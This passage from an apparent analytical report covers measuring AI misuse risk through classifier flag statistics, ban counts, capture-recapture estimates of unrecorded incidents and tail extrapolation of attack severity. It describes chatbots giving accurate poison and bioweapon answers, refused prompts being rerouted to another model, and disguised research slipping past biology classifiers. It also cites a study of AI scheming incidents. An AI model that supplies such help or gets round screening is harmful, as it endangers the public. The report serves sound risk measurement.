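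The plots that the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism counted show that some attackers consult chatbots. But such attackers are a tiny share of users, which limits what even an accurate classifier can achieve.

### One planner in 1,100 flags

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chatbot has a billion users and 100 of them are seriously planning a mass-casualty attack. Over a year, its classifier flags 90% of the planners and one in 10,000 other users.

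| | Planners | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 100 | 999,999,900 |
| Chance of a flag | 90% | 0.01% |
| Flagged users | 90 | about 100,000 |

One flagged user in 1,100 is a planner. Catching all 100 planners would raise that share only to one in 1,000. Reducing false alarms would help far more. At one false alarm per million users, there would be about 1,000 false alarms, and one flagged user in 12 would be a planner.

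The total is also almost useless for estimating the number of planners. If their number doubled to 200, the classifier would flag 90 more people, a rise of 0.09%. The number of false alarms would vary by about 300 from year to year by chance (the square root of 100,000), so the doubling would not be detectable in the total.

Counting every flagged user as an attempt would greatly overstate the risk. In the first section's invented example, an attempt had a 0.001 chance of ending in catastrophe. Applying that figure to all 100,090 flagged users gives about 100 catastrophes a year, while applying it to only the 90 planners gives 0.09, or about one every 11 years.

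A 90% detection rate is roughly what the best systems achieve on test questions. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that this OpenAI model refused 66% of high-risk biology prompts and correctly answered 99% of safe ones, while the top performers refused more than 90% of the high-risk prompts. Failing on 1% of safe prompts is 100 times the false alarm rate in the example. However, this comparison overstates the gap because most users never ask about biology.

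The example's false alarm rate is also low for a rate that covers a whole year of each person's use. *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a paper on defences against attempts to trick a model past its safeguards, reports a refusal rate of 0.05% on real traffic. If those refusals fell at random, a person who sent 1,000 messages a year would have a 39% chance of at least one. Keeping the yearly rate at one in 10,000 users would require a false alarm rate of about one in 10 million messages. In practice, refusals probably cluster among people who ask about sensitive subjects, so fewer users would get one. An analyst still needs to know whether a published rate refers to messages or people.

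Screening can still help find planners if people review the flags. If a reviewer needs ten minutes for each flagged user, eight or nine full-time staff could check all 100,090 in a year. If they uphold 90% of the flags on planners and 1% of the false alarms, about 1,080 people remain, which is few enough to investigate in detail, and 81 of them, or one in 13, are planners. This improvement depends on reviewers having evidence that the classifier lacked, such as earlier conversations. If they read only the same message, they may make the same mistakes.

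### What Anthropic's ban totals include

Anthropic (2026) reports that it banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, almost eight times as many as in the previous half-year.

| Period | Banned accounts | Appeals | Reversals | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July to December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4% |
| January to June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 3% |
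| July to December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
| January to June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

These totals do not separate weapons violations from spam, fraud or any other kind. Their stated scope has also widened. For the first two periods, Anthropic (2025) and Anthropic mention only violations of the company's Usage Policy, which sets out what people may do with its models. For the third, Anthropic (2026) adds breaches of its terms of service and of its rules on which countries it serves. The wording did not change in 2026, so the wider scope does not explain that year's jump.

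Fake accounts may make up part of the total. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes resellers who open thousands of accounts with false identities and stolen credit cards to get around its country restrictions. Banning one such network could add more to the total than all of the year's weapons cases.

The appeal figures do not give a false alarm rate either. Users appealed only 3.5% of the account bans from early 2026. If they had appealed the rest and succeeded equally often, Anthropic would have reversed 1.2 million bans instead of 42,000. The true number of mistakes could fall between those figures or outside them, because resellers have little reason to appeal bans on throwaway accounts and some wrongly banned users give up. The success rate tripled in 2026, perhaps because Anthropic made more mistakes or because a different mix of users appealed. Even a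 correct ban may be unrelated to a planned attack, since the user may only have broken the country rules.

### The reported ChatGPT queries

*Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* (Pearl, 2026) summarises a July 2026 Wall Street Journal report that hundreds of people around the world had asked ChatGPT how to make poisons and biological weapons. Experts in biology and terrorism later reviewed the exchanges and judged some of the answers accurate. OpenAI banned the users but did not notify the authorities. It told the Journal that most of the queries concerned poisons, and that it refers cases to law enforcement when it considers the danger credible.

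"Hundreds" cannot be turned into a rate because the period could be three months or a year. Pearl dates the queries to the summer of 2025, while The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* describes them as arriving since that summer. The number also seems too small to include every raw flag on a service with hundreds of millions of users. It more likely covers people whose conversations staff had already read and judged serious. Pearl thinks the Journal's story strongly implies that these were real users, not authorised testers, but an outside researcher like Esvelt would also look like a real user.

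The story is better evidence about ChatGPT's safeguards than about its users. Accurate answers show that a safeguard failed, whatever the user intended. OpenAI's decision not to contact the police could mean either that the users were harmless or that its threshold for referral was too high. According to The Decoder, executives also told staff that the models should not refuse too often, for fear of blocking health researchers. Such an instruction would reduce refusals even if users' questions stayed the same.

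The OECD's incident monitor recorded the story as a single entry, *AI Chatbots Provide Detailed Instructions for Biological Weapons, Exposing Safety Failures*. The monitor classifies it as an incident rather than a hazard and lists death and injury among the harms, but the AI-generated explanation is only that users could carry out attacks. An analyst who relied on that entry alone would count one harmful event, although there were hundreds of conversations and no reported victims.

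### Five biological cases and a 30-day search

Anthropic's September 2026 report describes five cases in which working scientists used Claude for research that could have supported biological weapons. Anthropic does not claim that the scientists intended harm.

| Work | What the biology classifier did |
|---|---|
| Grant application to alter a mosquito-borne virus | Blocked the requests |
| Plans for experiments on bird flu in mammals | Confined the work to Anthropic's weakest models |
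| Grant application on how poxviruses evade the immune system | Did not block it |
| Design of new molecules based on venoms, with a stated medical aim | Mostly let it through |
| Redesign of toxins for a national research programme | Mostly let it through |

A count of blocked requests would include the first case and miss most of the others. Anthropic built the classifier to keep novices away from known weapons that could cause a catastrophe, so it let the venom and toxin research through. Counting bans by reason would also have missed those two cases, because Anthropic banned the accounts for using Claude from countries it does not serve.

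The cases also show that accounts correspond poorly to people. The poxvirus application came through a reseller's account, which more than a dozen unrelated customers used to exchange tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. In another case in the same report, a small team that designed military drones had nine accounts and used eight only for ordinary freelance work.

Anthropic argues that open malice is often a sign of an unsophisticated actor, since a capable one would disguise the work as legitimate science. It cites Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers who mostly believed they were doing basic or defensive work. Such researchers could ask an AI model for help without any hostile intent to detect.

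If Anthropic is right, a classifier can have a high detection rate and still miss most skilled planners. Suppose 90 of the 100 planners in the earlier example are clumsy and ten are skilled, and the classifier flags 98% of the clumsy ones and 18% of the skilled. It would flag about 90 planners, 88 of them clumsy, and about eight of the ten it missed would be skilled. The flagged planners would then be a poor sample for estimating how likely an attempt is to succeed.

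This is a reason to look for disguised threats as well as obvious ones. Anthropic can compare openly hostile users only with the disguised users it has detected. In its account of cyberattacks, Anthropic reports that AI now lets individuals run campaigns that needed many skilled people a year earlier. If AI gave novices similar help in biology, a clumsy would-be attacker could become much more dangerous.

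Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states. It found roughly 35 separate research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science and some with notable potential for misuse. Counting this way is more useful than totaling flags, because the period is fixed, the search starts from who the users are, and each research effort counts once, however many messages it involved. But Anthropic does not say how many of the efforts had notable potential for misuse. An analyst also can't multiply 35 by 12 to get a yearly figure, because a project that lasts a year would appear in every month's search. And we learn little from the search about lone attackers, who have no institution to search for.

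### What the counts can support

A trend in flags is meaningful only if the rules stay fixed or the analyst can correct for changes. When a company updates its classifier, it can run the old and new versions on the same month of traffic. If the old version flags 100,000 users and the new one flags 15,000, dividing later counts by 0.15 makes them comparable with earlier ones. This correction works for the total, which consists almost entirely of false alarms, but it could badly overstate the number of users planning an attack, because the new version may still catch nearly all of them.

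Even when refused and flagged queries are counted the same way over time, the counts mostly reflect curiosity. CybersecAsia's *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions* (2026) describes a surge in queries about toxins and pathogens after OpenAI upgraded ChatGPT in the summer of 2025. A more capable chatbot might attract people planning attacks, but it would also attract students and testers. The counts are a reasonable measure of how many legitimate users the safeguards inconvenience, and a sudden jump can help a company decide where to look.

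Individual flags are more valuable as leads than as part of a count. Anthropic's first biological case began with a blocked grant application. Investigators traced it to a platform that served dozens of life scientists and sent prompts to a competitor's model when Claude refused them. They would not have learned this from a higher count of flags.

To use flags as evidence about attempts, an analyst would need several things that companies do not routinely publish:

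- The number of separate people or plots behind the flags, after removing known testers.
- The classifier version and review rules for each period, with the share of planted test queries that the system caught.
- The way staff found each case. Anthropic already does this for child abuse material. Its figures for early 2026 separate 12,614 reports based on matches with known images from 2,018 that came from a classifier for new material, so a reader can see how much a detection method adds. Weapons have no equivalent breakdown.
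- The results of investigating a random sample of flags, including some that reviewers dismissed.
- What the flagged people did outside the chat.

The random sample would have to be large. If investigators looked into 1,000 of the 100,000 flagged users and found no planners, the upper bound would be 3/1,000, or 300 planners among all those flagged. That would not rule out three times the number in the invented example. Investigating everyone whose flag survived review, plus a random sample of the rest, would be more efficient and would also show how many planners the reviewers had missed.

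Information about what users did after a query was refused or flagged would have to come mostly from the police and from suppliers of laboratory materials. Public figures on police involvement are too general to help. For example, OpenAI disclosed data on about 390 accounts in response to government requests in the second half of 2025, but that total covers every kind of investigation. The AI Incident Reporting Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in June 2026, would require developers of the most advanced models to report dangerous capabilities and safety incidents, including biological threats, within seven days, according to CybersecAsia. These reports would be far more useful if the authorities later recorded what their inquiries found. An analyst could then count the flagged users who went on to order materials or look for a laboratory, and use that count as the precursor frequency.

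## Estimating the misuse that nobody detected

Even a careful count of flagged queries covers only the misuse that a company noticed. Criminologists call the number of unrecorded crimes the dark figure, and the term also fits unrecorded AI misuse. If an analyst knew that 10% of AI-assisted frauds are recorded, 500 recorded frauds would imply 5,000 in total.

Adolphe Quetelet, a 19th-century Belgian pioneer of social statistics, assumed that the ratio of recorded to unrecorded crime was nearly constant, so that trends in the records would match trends in crime. Researchers disproved his assumption in the mid-20th century, as Haverkamp recounts in *An Overview of the Research on the Dark Figure of Crime* (2020). The ratio is no more likely to be constant for AI misuse. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* suggests that the AI Incident Database captures a shrinking share of incidents as AI becomes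 routine, while companies' counts rise as they spend more on detection.

### A total from two overlapping lists

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, tagging and releasing them, and later catching a second batch. If a fifth of the second batch have tags, the first catch probably contained about a fifth of all the fish. *Capture-Recapture Estimators in Epidemiology* describes how epidemiologists apply this method, called capture-recapture, to lists of patients, using identifying details instead of tags.

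Suppose, with invented numbers, that database A contains 300 AI incidents, database B contains 200, and 40 are in both. Database A therefore found 40 of B's 200 incidents, or 20%. If it also found 20% of all incidents, its 300 entries imply a total of 1,500:

total ≈ (incidents in A × incidents in B) / incidents in both = 300 × 200 / 40 = 1,500

The two databases together contain 300 + 200 − 40 = 460 separate incidents, which leaves a dark figure of 1,040.

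This formula tends to overestimate when the overlap is small, and it gives no answer when the overlap is zero. Chapman's correction adds one to each count and subtracts one at the end:

(301 × 201) / 41 − 1 ≈ 1,475

The correction matters more for short lists. If lists of 30 and 20 incidents have one in common, the simple formula gives 600 and Chapman's gives about 325. Chance also leaves a wide margin of error. For the longer lists, the 95% range runs from about 1,100 to 1,850, even if every assumption behind the method holds.

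### Whether AI incident databases meet the conditions

*Partial identification and dependence-robust confidence intervals for capture-recapture surveys* (Sun, Van Baelen and colleagues, 2020) lists three standard assumptions: the population is closed, so nobody enters or leaves it during the study; the lists are independent; and every member of the population has the same chance of appearing on a given list. Analysts must also match entries across lists correctly.

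A set of incidents from one calendar year is closed if both databases date them correctly, but many incidents have no clear date. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which a discriminatory algorithm contributed to false accusations of fraud against families. It is unclear when the algorithm came into use or when the harm ended. Disinformation campaigns can also run for years. If one database files a campaign under 2024 and the other under 2025, an analyst who compares only the 2025 entries will miss the match.

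Missed matches and duplicates both inflate the estimate. Finding only 30 of the 40 shared incidents would raise it from 1,500 to 2,000. If database B's 200 entries described only 120 separate incidents, the correct estimate would be 300 × 120 / 40 = 900. Both errors are likely with the two main databases, because the OECD monitor often splits one event into several entries, while the AI Incident Database sometimes groups several events under one title. Paeth and colleagues note that journalists also merge incidents into larger stories and leave out the details needed to tell them apart. *Under-Reporting of Road Traffic Mortality in Developing Countries*, which compared police and hospital records of road deaths, found that the choice of matching rules changed the results much more than unequal chances of capture did.

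Independence is the hardest condition to meet. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* says that the AI Incident Database and the OECD monitor probably share many of their news sources. If so, a widely reported incident is likely to enter both, and an incident that no newspaper covered is likely to enter neither. The overlap is then larger than it would be if the two databases were independent, which makes the estimate too low.

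The error can be severe when one database copies from the other. Suppose that 3,000 incidents occurred and that database A contains 300 of them, or 10%. Database B's editors find 178 incidents themselves, 18 of which are also in A, and then copy another 22 from A. Database B now has 200 entries and shares 40 with A, twice as many as independent lists of that size would share. The formula again gives 1,500, half the true number. Jones, Hickman and colleagues (2014), in *Recapture or Precapture?*, call such copied cases "precaptured", because they provide no information about the size of the population. An analyst who knows which entries are copies can remove them and calculate 300 × 178 / 18, which is about 2,967. The MIT tracker is an extreme case because it takes all its incidents from the AI Incident Database, so comparing the two would suggest that no incident had gone unrecorded.

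Lists can also overlap too little. If a company bans a plotter early enough to prevent an attack, the plot may never reach police records, and comparing bans with police cases would overestimate the total. *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country* points out that analysts cannot directly test whether the lists are independent or whether all cases are equally likely to appear on a list.

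A list built from a source other than news might be more independent. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) searched 183,420 transcripts posted on the social network X and found 698 incidents related to scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals its users did not intend. However, people who misuse AI on purpose have less reason to post evidence of it.

Finally, some incidents are more likely to be captured than others. Allmendinger and colleagues note that the databases overrepresent large, English-speaking AI companies, and severe incidents attract more coverage than minor ones. Suppose there are 200 severe incidents, each with a 60% chance of entering either database, and 2,800 minor ones, each with a 5% chance.

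| | True number | In database A | In database B | In both | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 200 | 120 | 120 | 72 | 200 |
| Minor | 2,800 | 140 | 140 | 7 | 2,800 |
| All together | 3,000 | 260 | 260 | 79 | 856 |

The pooled estimate leaves out more than two-thirds of the incidents, even though the databases operate independently. Separate estimates for severe and minor incidents are correct on average, but the estimate for minor incidents depends on an overlap of only seven incidents. By chance, the overlap could have been four or ten, which would have made the estimate 4,900 or 1,960, respectively.

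### Three or more lists

With three lists, an analyst can measure some of the dependence between them. Each recorded incident falls into one of seven groups, according to which lists it appears on, and the analyst has to estimate the size of the eighth, the incidents on no list. Statisticians usually fit a log-linear model, which describes the size of each group in terms of how much each list covers and how strongly the lists are linked. A model with every possible link has eight unknowns, but there are only seven counts, so the analyst must assume that at least one link does not exist.

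Jones and colleagues use English records of people with drug problems in 2009–10 to show how much this choice matters. Lists of people in treatment, arrested for possession or on probation contained 192,551 individuals in total.

| Assumption | Estimated number on no list | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment and probation are independent among people not arrested | 95,400 | 288,000 |
| Arrest and probation are independent among people not in treatment | 180,600 | 373,200 |
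| Treatment and arrest are independent among people not on probation | 211,500 | 404,000 |
| The link between any two lists is the same whether or not a person is on the third | 734,500 | 927,000 |

All four models fit the seven counts perfectly, so the data cannot show which is right. Standard practice is to prefer the assumption in the bottom row, but this gives a total of 2.7% of people aged 15 to 64, which experts consider infeasible. With prison records added as a fourth list, the best-fitting model gave an even less plausible total of 1.6 million.

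*The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation* (Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield, 2021) concludes that every population size estimate rests on an untestable assumption about how recorded cases relate to unrecorded ones. Analysts who can't justify such an assumption for their data should not publish an estimate.

Sun and colleagues offer a less drastic option, which is to put limits on the dependence and report a range. In the two-database example, 260 incidents are only in A, 160 are only in B, and 40 are in both. If being in A multiplies an incident's odds of being in B by k, then

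incidents in neither = k × 260 × 160 / 40 = k × 1,040

Under independence, k = 1 and the total is the original 1,500. If shared news sources could make k as high as 3, the total lies between 1,500 and 3,580, before allowing for chance. The upper limit on k is a judgement, but readers can see it and substitute their own.

### When detection depends on size

Undetected incidents distort a frequency-severity curve more when small and large events go undetected at different rates. In *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route*, Zens and Sigman (2026) estimated how many fatal incidents went unrecorded and how many people died in them. Their data came from the Missing Migrants Project of the UN's International Organization for Migration. The project recorded 1,562 fatal incidents and 25,712 deaths from 2014 to 2025. Zens and Sigman treated reports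 from international bodies, governments, charities and the media as four lists, and used a model in which an incident's chance of being reported could vary with the number of deaths.

The records include an estimated 53% to 72% of the fatal incidents but 62% to 81% of the deaths. The share of deaths is higher because the chance of a report rises from slightly above 60% for incidents with few deaths to about 75% for larger ones. The median estimates imply about 11 deaths per unrecorded incident, compared with 16.5 per recorded one.

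Most of the 12 versions of the model gave similar totals, but all of them rely on untestable assumptions about the unrecorded incidents. In addition, all four lists come from the sources that project staff noted for each incident. If staff often stopped after noting one source, the overlap would look too small. Zens and Sigman expect this to make their estimate of unrecorded incidents too low, but they cannot tell whether it makes the estimate of deaths too low or too high. By contrast, a smaller overlap makes the total too high in the simple two-list formula.

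A difference in recording rates like the one between 60% and 75% changes the slope of a severity curve only slightly, but a larger difference can make an extrapolation badly wrong. Suppose that 1,000 attacks a year kill at least one person, 100 kill at least ten, and frequency falls tenfold with each tenfold rise in deaths. The true tail exponent is then 1, and attacks that kill at least 10,000 people happen 0.1 times a year. Suppose also that records include 75% of the attacks that kill ten or more. The table shows what an analyst would infer by extending the line through the two recorded counts.

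| Share of smaller attacks recorded | Recorded attacks with 1+ deaths | Recorded attacks with 10+ deaths | Apparent tail exponent | Extrapolated attacks a year with 10,000+ deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 750 | 75 | 1.00 | 0.075 |
| 60% | 615 | 75 | 0.91 | 0.14 |
| 20% | 255 | 75 | 0.53 | 1.9 |
| 5% | 120 | 75 | 0.20 | 18 |

If the records miss the same share of attacks at every level of severity, the curve is too low but has the right slope. If they include only 5% of the smaller attacks, however, the extrapolated frequency is about 180 times too high. Multiplying the curve by a constant can't correct this error, so the analyst needs a separate recording rate for each range of severity.

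News-based records of AI harm probably favour events with significant, measurable harm, such as deaths, as Shaffer Shane and colleagues expect. Records of attempted misuse may have the opposite bias. If skilled attackers disguise their requests better, as Anthropic argues, an estimate based on recorded attempts will be too low.

An analyst with only one list can sometimes infer the missing cases from how often each offender appears on it. *A Stochastic Model for Estimating the Number of Offenders and Targets* (Pihur, 2022) develops such a method for Snapchat, where users can report people who harass them. If each target has a 10% chance of making a report, an offender with one target goes unreported 90% of the time, and an offender with 20 targets goes unreported 12% of the time. To estimate how many offenders nobody reported, Pihur assumes that the number of targets per offender follows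 a power law. The method is a poor choice for finding the shape of a severity curve because the analyst has to assume much of that shape at the start.

### Surveys, audits and planted cases

Victim surveys record crimes that nobody reported to the police. In *Estimating the Likelihood of Arrest from Police Records*, Fogliato, Kuchibhotla and colleagues (2023) used a US survey to estimate how the chance that a crime is reported varies with features such as injuries and weapons, and adjusted police records accordingly. They found that police learn of about half of violent offences.

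The same approach could correct fraud data for differences in how often victims report small and large losses. Suppose a survey finds that 5% of people who lose less than $1,000 to an AI-assisted scam report it to the authorities, compared with 50% of those who lose more than $100,000. Each report of a loss under $1,000 then represents 20 scams, and each report of a loss over $100,000 represents two.

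Victim surveys miss some offences too. Haverkamp describes a "double dark figure" of offences that victims do not recognise as crimes, have forgotten, or will not disclose even to researchers. Victims may also remember an old crime as recent, which inflates the count. Victim surveys cannot count requests for help with a weapon, because there is no victim to interview. Surveying offenders would not help much, because general surveys seriously undercount rare and stigmatised groups, according to *Problem drug use prevalence estimation revisited*.

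AI companies can instead audit a random sample of their logs. Every conversation has the same chance of being sampled, whether or not a classifier flagged it. Capture-recapture needs only one of its two lists to have this property, so the sample is an ideal second list. Suppose reviewers read a million of a company's billion conversations and find 50 cases of misuse, 20 of which the classifier had flagged. The classifier then catches about 40% of misuse, and the total is about 50,000 cases. At one minute per conversation, the audit would take about nine people a year.

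Audits work best for common problems. According to the *Pragmatic classification framework*, OpenAI has reported that about 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. A random sample of 10,000 users would include about 15 of them. But if 100 of a billion users are planning a mass-casualty attack, even a sample of a million has a 90% chance of including none. Reviewers can improve their odds of finding one by sampling more heavily from conversations that a classifier rates as suspicious, then giving those conversations less weight when they estimate the total. They would still find few planners whose requests look innocent.

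A company can measure how well it detects rare misuse by planting test cases. If staff submit 200 dangerous requests and the monitoring system catches 150, its detection rate is 75%, so 900 confirmed real cases would imply 1,200 in all. This works only if the planted requests are as hard to detect as the real ones. In the previous section's example, a classifier caught 98% of 90 clumsy planners and 18% of ten skilled ones, or about 90 people in total. If all the test cases resembled the clumsy planners' requests, the company would estimate a total of 90 / 0.98, or about 92, and conclude that it had missed two planners instead of ten.

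### Misuse outside every list

Capture-recapture can estimate only the number of events that had some chance of being recorded. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computer, where no company can see the requests, ban the user or audit the logs. Suppose another 1,000 incidents involve such models and never reach either database in the original example. Databases A and B still have 300 and 200 entries and share 40, so the estimate remains 1,500 although the true total is 2,500. Adding a third database that also depends on company reports would not correct the estimate.

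Victim surveys can count some frauds committed with AI, but victims rarely know which model a criminal used, and failed attempts may leave no victim. Planting misuse requests can test how well a company's monitoring detects them, but this method doesn't work for privately run models, which have no monitoring.

Analysts should therefore say which population their estimate covers, such as misuse of services that keep logs, and add private use as a separate term with its own range. Police searches of suspects' computers could provide a starting point. If investigators found evidence that 60 suspects had misused a commercial chatbot and 30 had misused an open-weight model, an analyst might add one private case for every two on commercial services. This ratio would probably be too low, because company reports may have led the police to some of the chatbot users.

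## Fitting the tail of a harm distribution and extending it beyond the data

After correcting the counts for unrecorded events, an analyst doing tail extrapolation fits a curve to the largest harms and extends it to sizes that nobody has observed. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with rare large events, provides a family of curves for this purpose but doesn't guarantee that the fitted curve will hold far beyond the data.

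### The generalised Pareto distribution

Averages of large samples usually follow a bell curve, even when the individual values do not. A similar rule applies to extremes. Suppose an analyst picks a threshold, discards every event below it, and records how far each remaining event exceeds it. For most distributions in common use, these excesses come closer to a generalised Pareto distribution as the threshold rises. Under that distribution, the chance that an excess is larger than y is

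(1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

where σ sets the scale and ξ, the shape parameter, determines how heavy the tail is. Chen and Wang (2024), in *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, note that no other family of distributions can be the limit, a result known as the Pickands-Balkema-de Haan theorem.

The limiting distribution must keep its shape when the threshold rises further. If excesses over 10 deaths follow the formula with ξ = 0.5 and σ = 10, then excesses over 30 deaths also follow it, with the same ξ and σ = 20. Other distributions change shape as the threshold rises and approach one with this property.

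The table shows how much the shape parameter changes the chance that an attack kills more than 110 people, given that it kills more than 10. It uses an invented σ of 10.

| ξ | Chance of more than 110 deaths | Tail |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0 | Stops at 110 deaths |
| 0 | 1 in 22,000 | Exponential |
| 0.5 | 1 in 36 | Power law with a tail exponent of 2 |
| 1 | 1 in 11 | Power law with a tail exponent of 1 |

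When ξ is positive, the far tail follows a power law whose tail exponent a is 1/ξ. In a pure power law, σ equals ξ times the threshold, and the exponent is easy to estimate:

a = number of events / sum of ln(size / threshold)

If five attacks kill 12, 14, 18, 25 and 60 people and the threshold is 10, the natural logarithms of each death toll divided by 10 add up to 3.81, so a is 5/3.81, or about 1.3. If the last attack had killed 600, a would be about 0.8. With so few events, a single one can change the estimate greatly.

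### Choosing the threshold

The theorem does not specify how high the threshold must be. If it is too low, ordinary events bias the fitted tail, and if it is too high, too few events remain to estimate the tail. Analysts commonly use three methods to choose the threshold.

One way to choose the threshold is to plot the average excess against it. For a generalised Pareto distribution this plot is a straight line, so the analyst picks the lowest threshold above which the plot looks straight. In the example with ξ = 0.5, the average excess is 20 deaths over a threshold of 10 and 40 deaths over a threshold of 30.

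A Hill plot shows the tail exponent estimated from the 20 largest events, the 21 largest, and so on. The analyst looks for a stretch where the estimate stays nearly constant, though some datasets have no such stretch. Chen and Wang suggest using roughly the top 1% to 5% of events. For the cost of fighting wildfires in Alberta, the plot settles at an exponent of about 0.85.

The last method is automatic. A computer tries every threshold and keeps the one that minimizes the largest vertical distance between the fitted curve and the data.

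### Tails with an infinite mean

If the tail exponent is 1 or less, the distribution has an infinite mean. The invented table in the first section has an exponent of 0.7, so each tenfold step in severity adds twice as many expected deaths as the one before, and the total grows without limit. With such a tail, the average of any real record is still finite, but it tends to rise as the record gets longer and includes larger events, so past average losses are a poor guide to future ones.

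Such exponents are common in published fits. Chen and Wang list values of 0.6 to 0.7 for both cyber losses and nuclear accident losses, and 0.65 for the size of detected frauds in firms. They also explain that the average-excess plot fails in these cases because it relies on a mean that does not exist.

Real harm has an upper limit because there is a finite amount of money to lose and a finite number of people who could die. An analyst can cap the distribution to make its mean finite, but the mean then depends on the cap. With an exponent of 0.7, raising the cap tenfold roughly doubles the expected harm. Chen and Wang warn that such corrections can mislead. The frequency of events above a fixed size does not have this problem, which is a reason to state regulatory limits that way.

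### How likely was an attack as deadly as 9/11?

Clauset and Woodard (2013), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, used a database of 13,274 deadly terrorist attacks from 1968 to 2007 to estimate the probability that at least one attack in that period would kill 2,749 or more people, their figure for the 9/11 attack on New York. They removed 9/11 from the data. The deadliest remaining attack was a coordinated truck bombing in Sinjar, Iraq, that killed about 500 people in 2007, so they had to extrapolate only to 5.5 times that toll.

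Their power law starts at 10 deaths, a level that 994 attacks reached, and has a tail exponent of 1.4. (They report it as 2.4 because they describe the chance of exactly x deaths, not of x or more.) The chance that one of these attacks kills at least 2,749 people is

(2,749 / 10)^(−1.4) ≈ 0.000385

Multiplying by 994 gives 0.38 expected attacks, which means a 32% chance of at least one.

Clauset and Woodard used a bootstrap to measure the uncertainty in this estimate. They drew a new list of attacks at random from the old one, allowing repeats, then refitted the curve and recalculated the probability. They did this 10,000 times. They also tried two distributions whose tails eventually become thinner than a power law's: a stretched exponential and a log-normal, in which the logarithm of the death toll follows a bell curve. Statistical tests could not show that either fitted better or worse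 than the power law.

In a comment published alongside the study, *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"*, Reich and Porter (2013) fitted a generalised Pareto distribution to the same attacks with three thresholds. The table combines the two sets of results.

| Model | Threshold (deaths) | Chance of a 9/11-sized attack, 1968–2007 | 90% range |
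|---|---|---|---|
| Power law | 10 | 30% | 20% to 41% |
| Power law | estimated in each bootstrap | 35% | 18% to 67% |
| Stretched exponential | 10 | 19% | 12% to 27% |
| Log-normal | 10 | 11% | 6% to 17% |
| Generalised Pareto | 10 | 9% | 3% to 18% |
| Generalised Pareto | 50 | 1% | 0% to 7% |
| Generalised Pareto | 100 | about 0% | 0% to 0.2% |

Clauset and Woodard concluded that 9/11 was not a statistical outlier, but Reich and Porter concluded that it was. Their average-excess plot suggested that a threshold of 10 deaths was too low and that 100 was high enough, but only 33 attacks killed more than 100 people. The fit to those 33 has a slightly negative ξ, which implies that no attack can kill more than about 3,300 people. That limit has no physical basis, and the 90% range for ξ includes values that imply no limit. Since 9/11 did happen, a forecaster should be wary of a model that makes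 an attack of that size nearly impossible.

The power law has its own problems at the top end. Mohler (2013) calculated that, if it were correct, there would be a 1% chance of an attack with more than 37,000 deaths in a 40-year period, which seems implausible for attacks with knives or guns. He also found that the automatic method of choosing a threshold favours fitting medium-sized attacks over fitting the largest ones. Clauset and Woodard had estimated a 37% chance of a 9/11-sized attack with explosives, but the estimate fell to about 4% when Mohler gave the 43 deadliest bombings a separate exponent.

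The ranges in the table may also be too narrow. Cui, Rohe and Zhang (2013) tested the bootstrap on simulated data, where they knew the true probability. A 90% range should contain the true value 90% of the time. The bootstrap's ranges did so, or nearly so, in four of the six tests, but in the other two they contained it only 64% and 71% of the time.

Clauset and Woodard (2013) replied in their *Rejoinder* that flexible models like the generalised Pareto are more likely to overfit as the threshold rises and the sample shrinks. They accepted that statistics offers no clear way to choose between models fitted to samples of different sizes. They gave some priority to the power law because it was the only candidate with a published explanation of why attack sizes would follow it.

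Clauset and Wiegel (2009), in *A generalized aggregation-disintegration model for the frequency of severe terrorist attacks*, describe two such explanations. In one, longer planning makes an attack deadlier but gives the authorities more time to stop it. If each extra month of planning doubles the potential deaths and 38% of plots survive each month, attack sizes follow a power law with an exponent of 1.4. In the other, terrorist cells merge and break up at random, which gives an exponent of 1.5 if deaths are proportional to cell size. The 9/11 attacks fit that assumption badly, since 19 hijackers killed almost 3,000 people. Both exponents are close to the observed one, but neither explanation has been tested directly.

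### The forecast for 2012 to 2021

Clauset and Woodard also forecast the chance of another attack on this scale between 2012 and 2021, under three assumptions about the number of deadly attacks a year.

| Model | 400 a year | 2,000 a year | 10,000 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power law | 12% | 46% | 94% |
| Stretched exponential | 7% | 31% | 82% |
| Log-normal | 4% | 19% | 64% |

Going from 400 to 10,000 attacks a year raises a forecast by a factor of at least eight, while switching models changes it by less than a factor of three. A tail fit therefore still needs a separate forecast of how often events will occur.

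No single attack in those ten years clearly matched 9/11. One of the deadliest was the massacre at Camp Speicher in Iraq in June 2014, in which Islamic State killed well over 1,000 military recruits. The group may have killed several thousand Yazidis around Sinjar that August, but over a longer period. An analyst could count those killings as one terrorist attack, many attacks or part of a war. Schoenberg (2013), another of the commentators, had warned that it can be very hard to decide where one event ends and the next begins.

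Even if no such attack happened in the decade, that barely helps to choose between the models. With 2,000 attacks a year, the power law gave a 54% chance of that outcome and the log-normal gave 81%, so it favours the log-normal by only 1.5 to 1.

### How error grows with distance

Clauset and Woodard extrapolated a short distance from a large dataset. Estimating the risk of AI-enabled attacks that kill a million people would require extrapolating much further. As an invented example, suppose ten attacks a year kill at least 10 people, and the tail exponent could be either 1.2 or 1.6.

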